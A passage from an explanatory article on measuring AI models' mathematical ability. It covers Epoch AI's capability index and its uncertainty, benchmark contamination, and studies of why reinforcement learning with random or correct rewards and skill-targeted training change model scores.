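Requiring proofs in Lean can also hide mathematical ability. When an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture in 2026, the written proof was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof used. A model that found such a proof could easily reach its spending limit before finishing the Lean version. On First Proof, it would get credit for the written proof.

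By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's *FrontierMath Erdős* page. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. A future model may therefore see some of the proofs in training. Evaluators can still compare new and old models fairly on the problems that were unsolved when the newer model's training data ended, but that set will shrink.

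### How does Epoch AI combine tests into one index?

Epoch AI's general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), puts models on one scale even if they have taken different tests. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula, a version of item response theory that treats a whole benchmark like a single question:

predicted score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = 1/(1 + exp(−*α*ᵦ(*C*ₘ − *D*ᵦ))).

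*C*ₘ is the model's capability, *D*ᵦ is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α*ᵦ is how quickly scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The mathematics index keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimates each model's capability from its mathematics scores alone. The estimate is the capability that minimizes the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.

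Suppose two mathematics benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, with difficulties of 150 and 170. A model scores 73% on the first, which by itself implies a capability of 160, and 50% on the second, which implies 170. Ignoring the penalty, the best fit to both is about 167.5. It is closer to 170 because scores near 50% change fastest with capability, so the same error in capability produces a larger error in the second score.

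Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty by resampling. Each time, it draws a plausible set of difficulties and slopes from the general index, picks the same number of mathematics results at random from the model's original set, with repeats allowed, and fits the capability again. It normally does this 10,000 times and reports the interval that covers the middle 90% of the estimates.

In the example, resampling picks only the first benchmark a quarter of the time, only the second a quarter of the time, and both half the time. The three estimates are 160, 170 and 167.5, so the interval runs from 160 to 170 even before adding the uncertainty about the benchmarks. Epoch AI requires only two mathematics benchmarks for a mathematics index. With so few, the interval shows how much the estimates from those two differ, but gives little information about how the model would do on a third.

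### What can the mathematics index show?

GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index and 170 on the mathematics index. Its mathematics results are therefore what Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general capability of 170. Mathematics scores also count towards the general index, so the model's mathematics is ahead of its other abilities by more than four points. If mathematics made up a third of the general index, for example, the gap would be about six points.

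Anthropic's models have tended to show the opposite pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that earlier Claude models scored below their general level in mathematics and above it in software engineering. By May 2026, the mathematics gap had almost disappeared, and Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores. These results are evidence of a real difference in profile between model families, because the index accounts for overall ability and each benchmark's difficulty.

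However, the mathematics index can't show whether mathematics is improving faster than other fields. If every new generation of models improved much more in mathematics than in anything else, mathematics scores would rise steeply with general capability, and the mathematics benchmarks would have steep slopes in the general index. A steep slope turns a large rise in score into an ordinary rise in capability, so the mathematics index would climb at about the same pace as the general one. The mathematics index can still show that one model has made a sudden jump, or that one company's models have moved ahead of their general level.

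The choice of benchmarks can also change the result. In the example with two benchmarks, removing the harder one would lower the model's index from 167.5 to 160. Writing Lean proofs draws on both mathematics and programming, so a mathematics index that included many formal proofs would probably favour models that are good at software engineering, as Claude models tend to be.

MathArena's overall score, which uses a similar formula for individual questions, gives an idea of how large these effects can be. Dekoninck and colleagues recalculated the ranking after leaving out one family of benchmarks at a time. Seven of the top ten models stayed in the top ten every time, but one of those seven moved by six places. They also left out individual tests and predicted models' scores on them from the remaining results, with an average error of 5.5 points.

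That error is larger than the gap between the two leading models, GPT-6.1 Sol at 80.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 77.8%. Their published intervals, 78.2% to 83.0% and 73.4% to 82.2%, cover only the variation expected from repeating the same evaluations, not the uncertainty from choosing different questions or kinds of test. The combined scores are good evidence that both models are well ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 54.3%, but they can't establish which of the two is better at mathematics in general.

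## Can a skill difference be traced to what changed between versions?

A new release usually combines several changes, so comparing two finished models seldom shows which change caused a difference in skill. Researchers can get better evidence from open models, because they can repeat the training with one thing changed.

### What can an outside tester hold fixed?

| What may change | How it could alter a skill profile | Can an outsider hold it fixed? |
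|---|---|---|
| Size | A larger model can store more theorems and definitions | No |
| Pre-training data | More text about a subject helps with problems in it | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for final answers may improve calculation more than proof | No |
| Default reasoning effort | More working helps most on long problems | Partly, because one label can mean different amounts of working |
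| Tools | Python can replace a technique such as modular arithmetic | Usually |
| System prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) | A request for short answers can cost marks on proofs | Mostly, by using the developer interface instead of the app |

Even if someone tests GPT-5-thinking and o4-mini-high with the same problems, instructions, tools and graders, any gap in their results could come from differences in size, pre-training data or reinforcement learning. A single comparison can't show how much each contributed.

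The effect of one change may also depend on another. Suppose that new pre-training data alone would raise a score from 60% to 62%, new reinforcement learning alone would raise it to 63%, and both together raise it to 70%. Half of the 10-point gain then comes from combining the two changes. Testing every combination of three changes would take eight models, and a company normally releases only one or two of them.

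How much reinforcement learning improves a model can depend heavily on the checkpoint (a saved copy from one point in training) it starts from, even for one architecture and one set of problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the same reinforcement learning to different checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Two checkpoints each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic word problems before reinforcement learning. In their best runs, one reached 8.5% and the other 55%.

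### Did o3-mini improve by thinking longer?

Outsiders can count the tokens in the reasoning of OpenAI's models, though they can't read the reasoning itself. *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Algaba and Ginis, 2025) used these counts to compare o1-mini and o3-mini on Omni-MATH, a collection of Olympiad-level problems. At medium effort, o3-mini was more accurate than o1-mini without using longer chains of reasoning. Within each model, accuracy tended to fall as the chains grew, even after controlling for problem difficulty.

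If o3-mini's reasoning chains were no longer than o1-mini's, extra length can't explain its higher score. But we can't tell from the study whether the improvement came from better pre-training, better reinforcement learning or a different model size, because all of these may have changed together.

Harder problems can lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, so the second result doesn't show that long reasoning causes errors. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy problems with 2,000 tokens each and 30% of hard ones with 10,000. It fails more often when it reasons longer, even if doubling its reasoning would raise both success rates. *Oolong* (2025), a test of reasoning over long documents, also found that longer reasoning went with lower accuracy and suggested the same explanation.

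Comparing several attempts at the same problem removes differences in difficulty between problems. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) did this with DeepSeek-R1 on the 2024 AIME and found several problems on which accuracy rose and then fell as attempts got longer. But an early mistake may also make an attempt longer, because the model keeps trying to recover from it.

Changing one model's effort setting is a better test, because the evaluator decides how much the model reasons. *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical tests, ran OpenAI's gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort. Performance generally rose with effort, although wrong answers tended to have longer reasoning. Sun and colleagues' AIME results also mostly rose with effort. More reasoning therefore usually helps, at least up to a point, even where the longest chains of reasoning are the least accurate.

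### What changes first during reinforcement learning?

Checkpoints of an open model let researchers track how a gain develops during training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) measured accuracy with a strict scoring rule that also depended on the answer's format and a lenient one that ignored format. Most of the early improvement was in formatting. About 86% of the total strengthening of the model's internal features happened in the first 50 training steps.

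The researchers then continued training for 2,000 steps from the point where it had seemed to level off. Lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, and strict accuracy also reached 40.8%, so bad formatting no longer lowered the model's score. The lenient gain is better evidence of improved mathematics than the early strict gain.

Formatting could easily distort a skill profile, because intervals and matrices are harder to write in a required format than whole numbers. A model that improved only at formatting would gain most on skills whose answers are intervals or matrices, and a reader of the profile would mistake that gain for better mathematics.

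The effect of reinforcement learning can also depend on when it begins. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it to several pre-training checkpoints of one model. When applied directly to a checkpoint, it expanded the range of problems the model could solve, but after fine-tuning on worked solutions, it mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. A developer who changes the fine-tuning may therefore change what the later reinforcement learning does, even with the same rewards and problems.

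### Can a model improve when its rewards are random?

Some Qwen models improved at mathematics even when their rewards had nothing to do with correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the software rewards some of them. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Normally the software rewards correct answers, but Shao and colleagues also tried giving every answer a 50% chance of a reward, regardless of its content.

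| Answers that earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| Answers matching a label known to be wrong | 24.1 points |
| Random answers | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

The model started at 49.4%. Training with feedback about correctness raised its score by 29 points, but the same procedure with random rewards raised it by about 21, so the feedback added only about 8. Without the random-reward run, a developer might have credited all 29 points to the feedback. Like a placebo in a drug trial, that run includes everything in the treatment except the ingredient being tested.

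The gains were smaller on newer problems and in other models. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct ones added 15.3. On the 2025 exam, released after the models' training data ended, rewards that ignored correctness changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. Llama and OLMo-2 models mostly improved little or got worse with random rewards.

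Part of the explanation is a habit Qwen already had. Before the training, 65% of its answers contained Python code, although it had no way to run any. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. After training with random rewards, the share with code reached 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that shift alone would have raised the score to

0.956 × 60.9% + 0.044 × 28.0% ≈ 59.5%,

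a gain of about 10 points, or nearly half of the total. This assumes that code helps as much on the problems where the model had not been using it.

Shao and colleagues tested the idea without any training by making each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Qwen's score rose by 15 points, to 64.4%, while the Llama models' scores fell by more than 20 points. Much of Qwen's gain from training was therefore available from one added sentence, but someone who saw only the scores before and after training might have concluded that the model had learned new mathematics.

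### Why would random rewards favour a useful habit?

On average, random rewards raise an answer's probability as often as they lower it. Shao and colleagues propose that training still favors some answers because of clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how far a token's probability can move in one round of updates, in proportion to its current value. With a limit of 20%, a token with a 2% chance can rise only to 2.4%, while a token with a 90% chance can never reach its upper limit of 108%. Habits that are already common can therefore grow more freely than rare ones. When the researchers removed clipping, the reliable gains disappeared, and performance in separate runs rose or fell by chance.

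*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this account, arguing that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains and that stronger models benefit because fewer of their randomly rewarded answers are wrong. It also discusses experiments by other researchers in which random rewards did not consistently improve performance and sometimes made it worse.

Contamination may also explain the random-reward gains. Wu and colleagues, who had found that Qwen could recite many MATH-500 problems, reproduced the gains on that test. They then tried newly generated arithmetic expressions that could not have been in the training data. Correct rewards steadily improved the model on these, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. They concluded that random rewards had mainly helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers. But long arithmetic is also a different task from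 the varied problems in MATH-500, so random rewards may have failed there because Qwen had no better habit for training to bring out.

Mao and colleagues' results suggest that contamination is not the whole explanation. On newly generated word problems, an OLMo-2 checkpoint from the end of pre-training gained an average of 4.3 points from random rewards, compared with 79.5 from correct ones. A slightly later checkpoint, from early in a second stage of training on more carefully chosen data, gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards. Most of that average gain came from four of the eight runs, which rose from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5%.

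Mao and colleagues trained both checkpoints on identical stored answers with identical random rewards to check whether the later checkpoint simply wrote better answers. The later one still gained more, 13.7 points against 2.9 with one set of answers and 4.5 against 0.6 with the other. The design is strong because the two models differ only in their earlier training. The result shows that the starting model matters, but not which part of the new data was responsible.

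The broader pattern is less regular than the paper's three developmental stages suggest. Across twelve checkpoints from the second stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, with gains above 10 points at only three checkpoints. A researcher who tested only one checkpoint could have concluded that random rewards help or that they hurt, depending on which one they chose.

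### How much of the gain was there before training?

A low starting score also inflates an improvement. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu objected that several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, had used baseline scores that were too low. According to Graphcore Research's commentary on that paper, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, the baseline for Qwen2.5-Math-7B should have been about 64.3% instead of 49.4%. That would cut the gain from random rewards to 6.5 points and the gain from correct rewards to 14.2.

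One likely reason, which Wu and colleagues found, is that the official chat template, which formats each problem as a conversation, sharply lowered the untrained model's score. They attribute much of the apparent gain from training to the model adapting to this template. The model was so sensitive to wording that even irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt raised its score by 19.4 points, as Shao and colleagues report in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*.

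The model trained with correct rewards scored 7.7 points higher than the one trained with random rewards. The dispute over the baseline doesn't affect this gap, because both runs started from the same model. A control run therefore guards against a wrong baseline as well as against crediting the wrong part of the training.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) adds evidence of a formatting effect. On LiveMathBench, a newer test that Qwen could not recite, the small gains came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. In October 2026, the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) still described the cause as an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Several causes may well contribute, in proportions that vary between models.

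Shao and colleagues warn in the February 2026 revision of their paper that large gains on Qwen may not reflect "genuine capability improvements". In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of a related training method, Robert and Qader (2026) ask for four checks before crediting a method with a gain: a control with random or empty information, equal computing budgets, a comparison of older and newer tests, and a replication outside the Qwen family. Published comparisons of closed models rarely include even the control.

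### How does training aimed at missing skills work?

The most direct way to link training to a skill is to train for that skill and see what improves. He, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training*, developed a method (STAT) that comes close to this. A stronger "teacher" model, GPT-4o mini, finds the skills that a small "student" model lacks and picks its training problems accordingly:

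1. The teacher labels every MATH problem with up to five skills, using the list that Didolkar and colleagues had produced with GPT-4.
2. The student attempts 1,000 problems set aside from the MATH test. A separate model scores each step of its working, and problems with low-scoring steps count as difficult.
3. For each of about 500 difficult problems, the teacher reads the student's working and names two or three missing skills. The counts form the student's missing-skill profile.
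4. For each missing skill, the software picks five training problems with that label. A skill that is missing more often therefore gets more practice.

In a second version, the teacher writes new problems for each missing skill, using three existing problems as examples. The teacher solves each new problem three times, and the software keeps the problem only if at least two solutions agree.

In one case, the student had to find a constant in the equation of an ellipse. It got the geometry right but made a mistake in a simple equation and concluded that any value would work. The teacher recorded "solving equations" as the missing skill, so the student practised equations. Choosing practice problems by similarity would have given it more ellipse problems.

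He and colleagues compared the methods on 4,000 other MATH test problems. Each method in the table used 9,500 pairs of problems and solutions.

| Student model | Before training | Random selection | Problems similar to the difficult ones | Problems chosen by missing skill | New problems for missing skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.0% | 27.8% | 27.4% | 32.4% | 34.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0% | 45.2% | 46.0% | 51.5% | 50.2% |
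| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.8% | 56.6% | 57.5% | 58.4% | 59.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on randomly selected problems added 2 points at most. The fairest test of the skill labels compares the third and fourth columns, because both methods started from the same difficult problems and differed mainly in how they chose practice material. Choosing by skill added 5.0 and 5.5 points for the Llama models but only 0.9 for Qwen. With 4,000 test problems, the standard error is about 1 point, so chance in the choice of problems is very unlikely to explain the Llama gains.

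The gains also extended to other tests. For example, Llama-3.2-3B's score on GSM8K rose from 73.0% to 80.2%. Its 10-point rise in pass@64 on the 2024 AIME is much weaker evidence, because it amounts to three problems.

### Did the targeted skills improve more than the others?

He and colleagues measured the ten skills that Llama-3.2-1B lacked most often. STAT improved nearly all of them, five by more than 10 points, with some of the largest gains in calculation and algebraic expressions. They don't report results for other skills, so the results don't show whether the targeted skills improved more than the rest.

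A breakdown by school subject partly answers this question. The model improved in nearly all of the seven subjects, and it improved most in the three related to algebra, where it had been weakest. This is consistent with a targeted effect, but many problems in other subjects also involve algebra, and a general improvement could be largest wherever the model had the most room to improve.

A clearer test would measure targeted and untargeted skills under both kinds of training. The effect specific to the targeting is

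(targeted gain − other gain) with STAT − (targeted gain − other gain) with ordinary training.

If STAT raised the targeted skills by 12 points and the others by 5, while ordinary training raised them by 4 and 2, the specific effect would be (12 − 5) − (4 − 2) = 5 points. Subtracting the second difference removes any tendency of the targeted skills to improve more than the others under any training.

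Another useful control would be to train one student model on a different student's profile. He and colleagues' three models mostly lacked the same skills, so the benefit may come more from practising basic algebra, which all three needed, than from diagnosing each model. GPT-4o mini's diagnosis was also unreliable, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with only 43% of the missing skills it named.

Kang and colleagues later retested STAT's two versions by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 examples at a time and testing it on MATH-500. The model scored 31% after training on STAT's selected problems, 59% after training on the teacher's new ones, and 50% after training on a random selection from another dataset. They attribute the low score to the short solutions attached to the selected problems. Because the random selection came with longer solutions from a different source, the retest doesn't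 isolate the value of choosing problems by skill. But the 28-point gap between two datasets built for the same missing skills suggests that the way solutions are written can matter more than which skills they practise.

*Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026) later used skill labels to guide reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B. This beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 1.9 points on six mathematics tests. Like STAT's overall score, that average doesn't show whether the gains were in the intended skills.

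### Would the same training produce the same gains again?

He and colleagues used a single random seed for all evaluations and don't report how much the results would vary if they repeated the training. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) studied this variation using 18 trained versions of two small models, one from DeepSeek and one from Qwen. Most of the versions came from different groups, which used different data and methods. Duan tested them on up to 1,532 competition problems, with 64 attempts per problem, and looked at problems the original model had solved at most about 10% of the time.

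Duan first measured how well separate runs agreed about which problems improved. If the average gains from two halves of the runs correlate at *r*, the reliability of the average over all the runs is

*R* = 2*r*/(1 + *r*),

and √*R* is the highest correlation with that average that any prediction could be expected to reach. An *r* of 0.68, for example, gives a ceiling of 0.90. The actual ceilings were 0.89 and 0.90, so the runs shared a clear pattern.

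The pattern of gains depended more on the starting model than on the problems. On problems that both original models sometimes solved, the average gains of the DeepSeek versions and the Qwen versions correlated at only 0.25. Reinforcement learning may therefore make a problem easy for one model but not for another.

Individual runs were much less predictable than the average. For the DeepSeek model, shared effects accounted for 28% of the variation in one run's gains, noise from the limited number of attempts accounted for 5%, and the remaining 67% was specific to the run. For the Qwen model, the shares were 36%, 7% and 57%. Most of the pattern in a comparison of one old version with one new one could therefore change if the developer trained the new version differently, or perhaps even if it repeated the same training.

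Problem labels barely predicted the shared pattern. A language model labelled each problem by topic, number of steps, amount of calculation, need for casework and several other features, which together explained 2% of the variation that was predictable in principle. The gains of one existing trained version predicted a new run's gains far better. These runs did not target particular skills, and the labels were broad, so training on number theory alone might still produce larger gains on problems with that label. But when ordinary reinforcement learning improves a model more on some problems than others, a topic label such as "geometry" probably describes the improvement poorly.

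For the two hypothetical Herons, the laboratory could train several copies of Heron 1 with extra number-theory problems and several with equally hard problems on other subjects. If retraining alone makes the modular-arithmetic score vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between one copy of each kind has a standard error of √2 × 5, or about 7 points, however many test problems the copies attempt. With four copies of each kind, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points, so the extra number-theory training would have to raise the average score by about 7 points more than the other training did before the laboratory could be fairly confident that it had caused the gain.
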